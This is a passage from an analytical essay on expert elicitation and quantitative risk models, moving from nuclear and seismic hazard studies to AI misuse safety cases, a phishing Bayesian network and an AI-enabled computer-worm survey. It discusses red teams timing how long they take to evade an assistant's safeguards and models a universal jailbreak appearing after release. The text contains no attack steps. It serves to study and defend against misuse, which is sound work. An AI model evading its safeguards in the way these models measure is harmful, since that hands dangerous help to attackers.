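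After the panel had discussed the evidence, an interviewer elicited each expert's distribution separately, so that a forceful or senior colleague could not pull everyone towards one answer. The analysts recorded the experts' reasoning along with their numbers, which addressed one of the main complaints about WASH-1400, that readers could not tell where its numbers came from. They then averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights. One of the method's principles was to preserve the uncertainty in the experts' answers, and how much is preserved depends on the averaging rule.

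### Combining two experts who disagree

Suppose expert A gives a 90% credible interval of 1 to 10 for some quantity, and expert B gives 100 to 1,000. Both distributions are lognormal, and the analyst trusts them equally.

One rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' percentiles. The combined 5th percentile is √(1 × 100) = 10, and the combined 95th is √(10 × 1,000) = 100. The combined interval, 10 to 100, is exactly the gap between the two experts' intervals.

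Another rule averages the probabilities. For any value *x*, the combined probability that the quantity is below *x* is

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}F_A(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}F_B(x)$$

The combined 5th percentile is the *x* at which this average equals 5%. Expert B gives almost no probability to such low values, so *F*ₐ must be 10% there. The combined 5th percentile is therefore expert A's 10th, or 1.3. Similarly, the combined 95th percentile is expert B's 90th, or 775.

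| Distribution | 90% interval | Mean | Probability between 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 to 10 | 4 | 5% |
| Expert B | 100 to 1,000 | 404 | 5% |
| Percentiles averaged geometrically | 10 to 100 | 40 | 90% |
| Probabilities averaged | 1.3 to 775 | 204 | 5% |
| Percentiles averaged arithmetically | 51 to 505 | 204 | 25% |

Geometric averaging treats the experts' estimates as two noisy readings of the same number, one too low and the other too high by the same factor. This can be reasonable, for instance if the experts used similar methods and made unrelated errors. But it puts 90% of the probability in a region where each expert put only 5%. It also ignores the size of the disagreement. If expert B had said 1 million to 10 million, the combined interval would be 1,000 to 10,000, still a factor of ten wide.

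Averaging the probabilities in effect assumes that one of the two experts is right and that each is equally likely to be. The resulting distribution has two peaks with very little probability between them, so it allows almost no chance that both experts are somewhat wrong. But it keeps the possibility of a value near 1,000, which expert B took seriously, and its mean is five times that of the geometric rule. If the quantity is a number of attacks and the decision depends on expected harm, that difference can easily determine the decision.

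The most informative fact here is that the intervals don't overlap, and neither rule uses it. At most one interval can contain the true value, even though each expert claimed to be 90% sure. Both experts may be overconfident, or they may have answered different questions, with expert A counting attacks by one group and expert B counting attacks by all groups. A short conversation could reveal the second problem, which no formula can detect. If the experts still disagree afterwards, averaging the probabilities seems the better default for estimating harm, because it doesn't produce a confident estimate that neither expert gave.

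The analyst must also choose how much weight to give each expert. The analyst can base the weights on how well the experts answer questions with known answers, but equal weights are simpler and give no expert a reason to feel slighted.

### The Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each carried out a large probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level within a given period. The inputs, such as where large earthquakes can start and how shaking weakens with distance, depend heavily on expert interpretation.

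The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that experts within each study reached significantly different conclusions, and that the two studies' mean hazard estimates also differed significantly. These differences mattered in practice because engineers use the hazard at a site to decide how much shaking a plant must withstand.

The mean is sensitive to how analysts treat a single expert. Suppose that four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the mean is about 1 in 4,800. Without the fifth expert, it falls 21-fold to 1 in 100,000. The median is 1 in 100,000 either way, and the geometric mean of all five is about 1 in 40,000. Two teams with identical data and nearly identical panels could therefore publish very different hazard estimates if one kept the outlier at full weight and the other persuaded that expert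 to reconsider. A review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of a different elicitation, on how often certain events occur, compares the geometric and arithmetic means as an outlier grows.

The commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven specialists. After four years, the committee published its guidance, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), which concluded that the differences in results came from procedure and not from technical disagreement.

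Their remedy was to make somebody responsible for the combined distribution. For simpler issues, a technical integrator reviews the evidence and the competing interpretations and builds the distribution. For the most contentious ones, a technical facilitator/integrator also convenes a panel of experts, has them challenge each other's interpretations, and then combines their judgements. The guidance has four levels of increasing complexity and cost.

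The committee's approach also changes what the distribution is meant to describe. Under the commission's current guidance, it should represent "the center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, and the five experts on a panel are a sample of that community. The fifth expert in the example should get a weight of one fifth if he speaks for a fifth of informed seismologists, but less if hardly anyone shares his view even after hearing his reasons. This is more sensible than letting the mean depend on who happened to be invited, but it gives the integrator a good deal of discretion, so a study needs thorough documentation and review to keep it in check.

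A National Academies panel that examined the guidance says the procedures will give stable results, but its report does not defend the probabilistic approach against other ways of assessing earthquake hazard. Stability means that a second team would get a similar answer, but that answer could still be wrong, because a whole community of experts can agree on a mistake. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, report on experience with the two most demanding levels. Budnitz (1998), in a summary of the project, says that its principles apply well beyond earthquakes.

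### When regulators accept elicitation

US siting rules require applicants to address uncertainty in the earthquake shaking that a plant must survive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the SSHAC guidance as a response to that requirement. For underground disposal of nuclear waste, the commission's *Branch technical position on the use of expert elicitation* sets out when formal elicitation may be warranted and which procedures the staff will accept in support of a claim that a repository complies with the regulations, though applicants who follow those procedures must still defend the answer.

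The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, describes expert judgement as necessary when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is very uncertain or too complex to model accurately. The commission's recent risk study used elicitation for human error, for accidents while a reactor is shut down or at low power, and for coolant leaks through connected systems. The guidance leaves some of the questions above open. It discusses whether linear or geometric combination is better, and lists advice on weighting experts as future work.

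Regulators use failure records where they exist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that its reactor office asked in 2004 for new component failure probabilities for its standard plant models, and that its researchers took them from a database of equipment performance. Lewis and colleagues had similarly recommended in 1978 that the commission use absolute probabilities in regulation only for systems with adequate data, decided case by case, and continually update the estimates with new failures. For other systems, they thought fault and event trees were still worth drawing because they show which accidents matter most.

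### What a model of AI misuse lacks

Reactor analysts can count attempts to use equipment as well as failures. For example, every plant tests its diesel generators, so analysts with a log of 12 failures also know how many attempts there were. Reports of cyberattacks, by contrast, mostly describe attacks that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many others failed or were abandoned.

Known physics also limits the estimates a reactor expert can plausibly give. The amount of hydrogen available limits the pressure a hydrogen burn can produce, and experiments on a scaled-down containment can test estimates within that limit. There is no comparable constraint on estimates of how many people would use an AI system to attack a hospital.

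Reactor designers know what parts their plant contains, yet some members of the Lewis group had a "nagging uncertainty" that an important accident sequence was missing from the trees. In a misuse model, an attacker can choose a route that the analyst never drew, and can change it once defenders respond. Reactor operators can adapt too, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. WASH-1400 gave them no credit for this, which Lewis and colleagues considered a major reason why the study might overestimate risk. Because attackers and defenders both adapt, leaving adaptation out of a misuse model could bias the estimate in either direction.

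The number of attackers and their persistence are therefore more like human error and earthquakes, for which the commission still consults experts, than like pump failures. But the commission's panels fill particular gaps in a model otherwise based on equipment records and engineering calculations, whereas most of the inputs to a model of AI misuse have to come from judgement.

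## AI safety cases and risk thresholds that run on assumed inputs

Before releasing an AI assistant with dangerous capabilities, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that its safeguards will keep misuse rare. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for a hypothetical developer whose assistant would help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They describe its risk model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

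### From a red-team test to expected damage

The evidence starts with a test in which a red team, people paid to get round the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer. If the live system would have banned a member's account, the developer adds the time the member would have lost to the ban. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, and the developer merges and extrapolates these curves.

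The uplift model then converts the delay into damage:

$$\text{uplift} = a\,D\int_0^\infty \left[\,p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\,\right] f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *f* is the distribution of the time *t* that people put in. The two *p* curves give the chance of success after time *t*, with the safeguarded assistant and with no AI assistant. The developer derives the safeguarded curve, rather than estimating it directly, by taking the curve for the unguarded assistant and moving each point later by the time it takes to evade the safeguards.

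| Input | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Single value | Threat experts |
| Damage per success | Single value | Threat experts |
| Time people invest | Distribution | Threat experts |
| Chance of success without AI | Curve | Threat experts |
| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Curve | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Requests made per day | Single value | Threat experts, using capability tests |
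| Time needed to evade safeguards | Distribution | Red team, then extrapolation |

Only the last input comes mainly from a test. Clymer and colleagues chose this simple form because it is easy to understand. They admit that some of the model's assumptions, such as a fixed number of attempts each year, are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For example, they want the figure for requests per day to be an upper bound.

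The single values for attempts and damage can be enough, because the developer's threshold applies to expected damage and these two inputs multiply everything else. If they are independent of the other inputs and of each other, distributions with the same means give the same expected damage. But each single value must be a mean, and an expert asked for a typical number of attempts may well give a median.

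Clymer and colleagues print no values for these inputs and refer readers to an interactive website, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10 people a year make an attempt, and each success does $100 million of damage. Six give up after one month, three after four months and one after a year. With the unguarded assistant, the chance of success grows with the square of the time invested, from 0.1% after one month to 1.6% after four and 14.4% after twelve. Without AI, people progress a quarter as fast as they do with the unguarded assistant. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so people with the safeguarded assistant progress half as fast as those with the unguarded one.

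Expected damage is then $1.24 million a year with no assistant, $19.8 million with the unguarded one and $4.95 million with the safeguarded one. The uplift is therefore $18.6 million for the unguarded assistant and about $3.7 million for the safeguarded one. If the developer's threshold is $9 million, it can release only the safeguarded assistant. The 10% of people who persist for a year account for 73% of the damage, and the red team's results contain no information about how common such people are.

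### How much warning the developer gets

Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing after release. The jailbreak makes the assistant answer everything as if it had no safeguards. People already partway through an attempt speed up, and the risk climbs over the following months. In their example run, it reaches the threshold after three months. They conclude that the developer has enough time because they assume it can fix the problem or restrict access within one month, a figure they call arbitrary.

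The invented example gives almost the same result. If the safeguards fail more than a year after the assistant's release, the uplift rises from $3.7 million to $9 million in 3.2 months. Now suppose the red team's results are the same but there are 20 attempts a year instead of 10. The uplift before the failure is $7.4 million, still below the threshold, so the developer still releases the assistant. But after the failure the uplift reaches $9 million in about two weeks, and a developer that needs a month to respond is too late.

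Even the choice of average affects the warning time. The lognormal distribution for 2 to 50 attempts a year has a median of 10 but a mean of 16. Using the mean instead of the median cuts the warning time from three months to about five weeks.

The published Monte Carlo simulation does not show this sensitivity because it varies only the times at which people start their attempts and keeps the other inputs fixed. Variability in timing averages out over many runs, and the fixed inputs leave out epistemic uncertainty about how many people make attempts and how long they persist. The resulting smooth curve could easily give a reader too much confidence in the three-month figure.

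### A Bayesian network for phishing

The safety case takes its threshold as given. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) ask how a developer would know it had reached a threshold. They reviewed the cyber thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and found mostly yes-or-no cut-offs with undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few thresholds were numerical. For example, Magic set one at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI set one in an early draft at a doubling of productivity on key tasks, but later removed it.

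They propose replacing the cut-offs with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain variables joined by arrows. Each variable, or node, has a few possible states. The analyst assigns a probability to each state of any node that has no arrows leading into it. Every other node has a table that gives the probabilities of its states for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

The nodes in Jackson and colleagues' phishing network include how well AI writes, how credible the message is, who the attacker is, how often defences detect the message and how fast defenders adapt. Another node, the AI-enabled increase in the volume of attacks, has four states. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues would fill in the probability tables for all these inputs from capability tests, incident data and research, and use formal expert elicitation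 where data are scarce. They present the network as an illustration and concede that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities.

A small invented network shows where the difficulty lies. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an automated AI system persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages. Assume that this detection rate applies to both kinds of message, and that organisations without an AI filter stop nothing. The table for the final node is then:

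| Message | AI filter | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | No | 54% |
| AI-written | Yes | 1.5% |
| Traditional | No | 12% |
| Traditional | Yes | 0.3% |

The experiment did not measure two other inputs to the network, the share of messages that AI writes and the share of organisations with a filter. If both are 50%, a message has a 17% chance of getting a click. If the filter share is 90% instead, the chance falls to 4%. Changing this one assumption changes the result fourfold, even though the 54%, the 12% and the 97.25% came from a careful experiment.

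An analyst can also run the network backwards, from an outcome to its likely cause. With both shares at 50%, learning that someone clicked should raise the analyst's probability that AI wrote the message from 50% to 82%. This is a good reason to use the method, because a simple product of averages cannot do it.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that a network avoids the false precision of single scores because it gives each node a probability distribution, but this is only partly true. The distribution covers the states a node could be in, while each entry in the tables is still a single number. If the true click rate in real offices might be anywhere from 20% to 60%, an entry of 54% doesn't show that range. To show it, the analyst would have to give the entry its own distribution and run the network many times. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because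 simulation typically needs historical data, but analysts also run simulations on assumed distributions, and a network needs much the same numbers.

An analyst can express doubt about an expert's number by treating it as if it came from an imaginary data set. Suppose an expert puts the click rate at 30% and the analyst counts this as 10 imaginary messages with 3 clicks. If real data then show 54 clicks in 100 messages, the combined estimate is 57 out of 110, or 52%. If the analyst instead counts the expert's number as 1,000 messages, the estimate is only 32%. Jackson and colleagues suggest making the imaginary data set larger when the expert is more confident. That seems backwards, because confident experts are often overconfident, and the most overconfident expert would be the hardest to correct. The expert's record on questions with known answers would be a better basis.

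### What assumed inputs are good for

In principle, both proposals take their numbers from experts or data. They use made-up or illustrative material to show how the method works, and assumed inputs are fine for that purpose. The invented safety case above shows that warning time depends on the number of attempts. Finding this did not require an expert panel, and a panel like those for NUREG-1150 would have been wasted on a formula that might still change.

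Assumed inputs are also easy to inspect and replace if the analyst publishes them. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would estimate the annual risk better if they were asked for it directly instead of being asked about single steps of an attack. The defence of the explicit model was that its structure makes disagreements clear, as breaking questions into parts did for the reactor panels. The structure has this benefit whether the inputs are assumed or elicited, even if the final number is inaccurate.

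A problem arises when a developer uses the number to justify a release, because the developer wants the case to succeed and also chooses the inputs, or at least the experts who supply them. It could try 10, 15 and 20 attempts a year, see that only some of these leave enough warning time, and publish one that does. Every input would look reasonable, and a reader could not know about the other runs.

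Clymer and colleagues' safety case cites expert assessment as evidence at seven points, including for the claims that the model's assumptions and inputs are conservative. It describes the inputs as "surveyed judgements" but gives no rules for choosing the experts, recording their reasons or combining their answers, so a developer could follow the outline faithfully by running a careful expert panel or by asking two colleagues.

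An easy improvement would be to publish the input value at which the conclusion changes. In the invented example, the developer has at least a month's warning as long as there are no more than 16 attempts a year. Outsiders can debate whether 16 is a safe limit without agreeing on a best estimate, and the developer gains nothing by lowering its own estimate from 14 to 10, since both are below 16.

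Staff at the AI Security Institute helped to write the safety case, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several options. A developer could instead argue that its system is too weak to add much risk even without safeguards, or it could help society to withstand attacks. These alternatives also require judgement about attackers and damage.

### Conservative values instead of distributions

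An analyst who can't defend a distribution for an input may still be able to defend a pessimistic value. If the estimated risk is below the threshold even with pessimistic inputs, the exact values do not matter. Clymer and colleagues use pessimistic assumptions throughout. They give the red team at least the resources a novice would have, let its members pick the easiest requests first, and do not penalize repeated wrong answers. Real attackers would have fewer of these advantages.

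Choosing pessimistic values works well for one or two inputs, but the pessimism compounds as more are added. In the earlier four-factor model of criminal groups, setting every input to the top of its 90% credible interval (80 groups, 50 attempts each, an 8% success rate and $10 million of damage) gives a yearly harm of $3.2 billion, 26 times the simulated 95th percentile. Only about 1 in 1,500 simulated draws would exceed that total, even though the analyst gave each input a 5% chance of exceeding its chosen value.

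A regulator with a $20 million limit would then block almost everything. With the other three inputs at their pessimistic values, the success rate would have to be below 0.05% to stay under the limit, which is a tenth of the lowest value in its range. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. False alarms could also make the threshold less safe in the long run, since a company that fails every test has a strong incentive to relax its assumptions until it passes, and nobody can easily tell whether it has relaxed them too far.

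They suggest spending more effort where the pessimistic assumptions overstate risk the most. A developer could study how many requests people would really make at each stage of an attempt, instead of using one upper bound throughout, or give the red team requests in a realistic order. But this requires the evidence or more careful judgement that the conservative value was supposed to make unnecessary.

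A safety case can also easily be conservative about the wrong thing. A red team whose members are all more skilled than the average novice might still miss a jailbreak that one of a million users finds and posts online. Clymer and colleagues recognise this and want red-teaming to continue after release. Their simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not attract more attackers. This is optimistic, although newcomers would need time to become dangerous.

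A cautious expert is most likely to go wrong when estimating the chance of success without AI. Someone who worries about underestimating attackers might set it high, which makes the world look more dangerous but reduces the estimated uplift from AI. In the invented example, if people without AI progress half as fast as those with the unguarded assistant, rather than a quarter as fast, they are exactly as successful as people with the safeguarded assistant. The estimated uplift then falls from $3.7 million to zero, and the AI system looks harmless.

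## A computer-worm model estimated input by input and as a whole

The safety case for misuse safeguards did not include values for its inputs. Halstead and Righetti (2026) publish their own input values in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, alongside outside experts' and forecasters' answers to the same questions. They also asked these outsiders to estimate the total risk directly, so readers can compare that estimate with one calculated from the inputs.

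A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, study worms that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, the two best-known examples, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. Both used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. They conclude that the hardest step in making such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", an especially powerful means of breaking into widely used software. They ask how much the risk would grow if AI made that step easier.

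### The formula and the hypothetical test result

The model sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from about a million hobbyists to about five top-tier states. For each class *i*, the yearly probability of an attack is

$$p_i = C_i \times W_i$$

*C* is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year, and *W* is the probability that at least one member would be willing to if able. The expected damage is then

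$$\text{expected damage} = D\left[1-\prod_i (1-p_i)\right]$$

where *D* is the damage from one attack and the bracket is the chance that at least one class attacks. If one class had a 10% chance and another 20%, the bracket would be 28%, because adding the two would count the years in which both attack twice. The model covers only the first major attack in a year, since that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

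Halstead and Righetti calculate this once for a world in which AI improves no further, and again for a world in which a study finds that access to frontier AI enables 25% of lone professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. The difference between the two calculated values is the risk that AI adds. They also assume that willingness and damage are the same in both worlds and that defenders get no benefit from AI.

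Stating the test result this way means respondents don't have to interpret a benchmark score. But somebody still has to judge whether a real evaluation shows that a quarter of such hackers would succeed.

### Who answered, and how

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. The organisers invited 33 people. Some were cybersecurity experts chosen because they were easy to reach, and the rest were superforecasters, chosen for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Participants received about $700 on average.

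In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered the first wave of questions, though two of the experts answered a shortened version. They estimated capability and willingness over three months, as well as the total risk. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered a second wave, which covered capability and willingness over a year.

Respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities, to avoid anchoring the respondents' answers. They did not discuss their answers with each other or with the authors, so this was not a Delphi study. In future surveys, Halstead and Righetti would prefer to share the full report, including their own estimates, because that would make disagreements easier to understand.

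The simulation builds each input's distribution from three percentiles, either as a lognormal cut off at 0 and 1 or as a beta distribution. The choice between the two typically changed the median result by less than 20%. The published comparison summarises each group by its median answer, which a single answer can change a lot when there are only four experts. If they had answered 1%, 5%, 50% and 60%, the median would be 27.5%, but dropping the highest answer would make it 5% and dropping the lowest would make it 50%.

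### Where the inputs disagree

The table gives median baseline estimates in per cent, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters. Capability is the product of the last two columns.

| Class of attacker | At least one is willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Lone professionals | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
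| Groups of about ten | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| Second-tier states | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| Top-tier states | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

Respondents all agree that some hobbyists would want to attack but lack the ability, and that top-tier states have the ability. They disagree about whether organised groups and states would want to attack, and about what attackers between hobbyists and top-tier states are able to do. The disagreement is as wide within each group of respondents as between groups. Some experts gave second-tier states a 1% to 5% chance of developing an elite exploit, while others gave them more than 50%.

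The three sets of estimates are also less independent than they look, because Halstead and Righetti moved their own figures towards the survey's where the evidence on capability was ambiguous. They did this for the ability of groups and second-tier states to develop exploits, and for the ability of the three least skilled classes to do the rest of the work.

They did not do this for willingness, and their ranges there are surprisingly narrow. They report low confidence in their estimates for groups and states, yet their 90% intervals are 2% to 5% for both groups and second-tier states, and 1% to 5% for top-tier states. The simulation uses these intervals and not the stated confidence, so the result does not reflect their low confidence.

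The historical record alone does not justify such narrow ranges. For second-tier states, they argue partly from North Korea, which launched no such worm between 1998 and 2009 although it was probably able to. They take this to imply an upper bound of 8% a year, but even a yearly risk of 22% would have left a 5% chance of twelve years without one. For top-tier states, they count one attack in 26 years, or about 4% a year, and a single event is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 17%. Their other arguments, such as the diplomatic damage from an attack that spreads out of control, may justify a lower figure, but these are judgements about motives, and the respondents evidently judged motives differently.

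Putting the medians into the formula gives a yearly chance of a major attack of 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. The experts and superforecasters are worried about different attackers, though their totals are fairly close. Top-tier states account for 32 percentage points of the experts' total and 5 of the superforecasters'. The superforecasters see more danger from second-tier states (12 points) and groups (11 points). Halstead and Righetti find that this disagreement is especially large once AI helps the attackers. The source of the risk matters for policy because respondents expected safeguards on AI models to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

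The formula also treats the classes as independent, although better software security would make attacks harder for all of them. If the classes' chances were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters' 26% would fall to 12%.

### The direct estimates

In the first wave, respondents estimated the probability of at least one worm attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more in damage. Given the hypothetical test result, the experts' median rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the superforecasters' rose threefold to 15%. The baselines were therefore about 12% and 5%.

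Respondents also divided their probability among bands of total yearly damage, the highest being $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The organisers multiplied each band's probability by its damage, added up the results and let respondents correct the total. The median total rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for superforecasters.

The answers to both questions therefore suggest that AI would multiply the risk by about three to five. The dollar amounts agree less well. In the model, AI adds roughly $1–10 billion a year, with wide intervals, while the medians of the direct estimates rise by $52 billion and $23 billion.

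One reason is that the direct question covers all attacks in the year. Another is that Halstead and Righetti did not survey anyone for the damage input. They assigned it a range of $1 billion to $150 billion, based on estimates for past worms and on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's. Respondents to the direct question could go higher, and the median expert gave a 0.095% chance to the band above $1 trillion. At the band's midpoint of $5.5 trillion, that probability adds $5 billion a year to the expected damage, nearly 50 times as much as the 20% chance the median expert gave to damage between $100 million and $1 billion.

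Much of the remaining gap may come from comparing a median with a mean. The charts of the model's results mark the median of the simulated distribution. If $1 billion and $150 billion are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the median damage is $12 billion but the mean is $39 billion. The next table uses this distribution and the median inputs to calculate the baseline estimates requested in the direct questions.

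| Baseline, per year | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack, from the inputs | 2% | 21% | 14% |
| Chance of a $10 billion attack, asked directly | – | 12% | 5% |
| Mean damage, from the inputs | $1.6 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Mean damage, asked directly | – | $15 billion | $10 billion |

The close match in mean damage is partly luck, since the inputs came from the second wave and the direct answers from the first. Still, it casts doubt on how the authors treat the direct totals. They call the baseline totals implausible because these are about ten times the historical average of $1 billion a year, and they put more weight on their other methods. But the respondents' own inputs lead to the same totals when damage enters the model as a mean, which is what an expected loss requires.

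The direct answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. If attacks of $10 billion or more cause nearly all the damage, a 12% chance of one and an expected loss of $15 billion imply that such attacks average about $130 billion. For the superforecasters the average would be $200 billion, above the top of the authors' range. Either the respondents expect far larger worms than the authors do, or their answers to the two questions are inconsistent.

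History gives a rough check on the baseline. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the cost of all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and finds the data too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. A billion-dollar worm is easier to notice, and Halstead and Righetti count two between 2009 and 2025. If the experts' 38% a year were right, the chance of two or fewer in 16 years would be only 3%. At the superforecasters' 26%, it would be 18%. The authors' 4% may instead be too low, since it gives a 14% chance of two or more. The record therefore counts against the experts' inputs but does little to show which of the other two is more accurate, especially as both worms relied on the same leak and so are hardly independent.

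### What agreement between the two routes can show

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents for both inputs and direct estimates, partly to check whether the model left something out. If the direct estimates had been far above what the inputs implied, the model might have been missing a kind of attacker or a route to harm. Rough agreement is evidence that the formula reflects how respondents think about the problem and that nobody made a large arithmetic mistake.

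Agreement between the two estimates is much weaker evidence that they are right. The same people supplied both, after reading the same 16 pages. If they overestimate how many states would use a worm, both estimates will be too high. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates would reduce the typical error by only 5%, compared with 29% if the errors were unrelated. The correlation would also make the estimates more likely to agree, which makes their agreement less informative.

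The briefing is a particular concern for the finding that elite exploits are the main obstacle to worms. Respondents' estimates support this finding, and the authors treat the threefold rise in risk as further support. But the respondents had just read an abridged report about this threat, and some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts. It would be more convincing to ask a separate group the direct question after a neutral briefing, or one written by someone who thinks another step is harder.

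### For and against breaking the question into parts

Halstead and Righetti cite research in which people sometimes estimated more accurately after dividing a question into smaller ones. They also cite several studies in which simple forecasting models did as well as or better than complex ones, especially when data were sparse. More inputs create more chances for correlated errors and give the analyst more choices that readers cannot easily check. The worm model is a compromise that separates ability from intent but does not include an estimate for every stage of an attack.

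SaferAI, whose cyber models go down to individual attack steps, defended the finer approach in the LessWrong discussion mentioned earlier. It said experts at its workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. It also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996, listed in a standard textbook on elicitation, as evidence that questions about the parts produce better judgements than one question about the whole. It conceded that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and that multiplying the answers together might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

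The commenter who preferred direct questions thought that narrow questions shouldn't be chosen just because experts agree on the answers more easily. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. The formula may also omit something more important than any of its inputs. For instance, more attackers appear when attacks become profitable, and defenders spend more when losses grow. An expert who estimates the total can allow for both. SaferAI replied that such experts would rely on private models and might picture quite different scenarios while appearing to answer the same question.

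The worm survey gives each side some support. On its narrow questions, experts and superforecasters differed sevenfold about the willingness of top-tier states, but their estimates of total baseline damage differed only by half. This supports asking about the parts, since the totals alone would have hidden the disagreement. But the direct question showed that respondents gave some probability to trillion-dollar damage, which the range assigned in the paper nearly excludes. Each method revealed a problem the other would have missed, and that seems a better reason to use both than the hope that they will agree.

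The choice of method hardly matters for the decision Halstead and Righetti care about most, which is whether AI companies should test for this capability, because an added risk of either $1 billion or $50 billion a year would justify a test. Choosing safeguards is harder because it depends on which attackers AI would help, and respondents disagree on the parts of the model that cover this.

### One capability level for a whole class

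The model multiplies the probability that a randomly chosen member of a class is capable by the probability that at least one member is willing. This works only if the willing member is as capable as everyone else, so Halstead and Righetti assume that either every member of a class can launch a worm or none can.

The hypothetical test result contradicts this assumption because it describes variability among lone professionals, a quarter of whom succeed. The survey's respondents put the number of such hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so between 2,500 and 25,000 of them could develop an elite exploit. An analyst who enters 25% as the class's capability turns this variability into epistemic uncertainty, with a 25% chance that they all can and a 75% chance that none can.

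The table shows how much this changes the chance that at least one willing hacker succeeds. It uses the 25% from the test result and the authors' baseline estimate of 8% for the rest of the work.

| Willing hackers | All share both abilities | Only exploit ability varies | Both abilities vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 8% | 87% |

If everyone shares the same abilities, extra willing hackers don't make an attack more likely. If only the ability to develop exploits varies, ten willing hackers will almost certainly include someone who has it, and the 8% becomes the upper limit on the probability of an attack. This version seems closest to the evidence, because the 8% mostly reflects doubt about how hard the remaining work is for anyone at that level. If both abilities vary, a hundred willing hackers make an attack likely.

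With ten willing hackers and a mean damage of $39 billion, the expected loss is $0.8 billion, $2.9 billion or $7.1 billion a year, depending on the column. This assumption can move the estimate across most of the model's $1–10 billion range. The simulated intervals do not reflect it. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge a related weakness, that willingness depends on how many actors a class contains, and say a separate input for that number might have been better.

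For states, the same assumption could make the estimate too high. The authors think North Korea is the second-tier state most likely to launch a worm, but they also take WannaCry's reliance on leaked tools as evidence that North Korea could not develop an elite exploit itself. If other second-tier states are more capable but unwilling to attack, the 33% assigned to the class overstates the ability of the one state that might attack.

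## Nine cyber models that ask experts to read benchmark scores

The worm survey spared its respondents the task of interpreting benchmark scores. SaferAI makes that interpretation part of the elicitation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply its method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The method has six steps:

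1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations. It keeps nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI.
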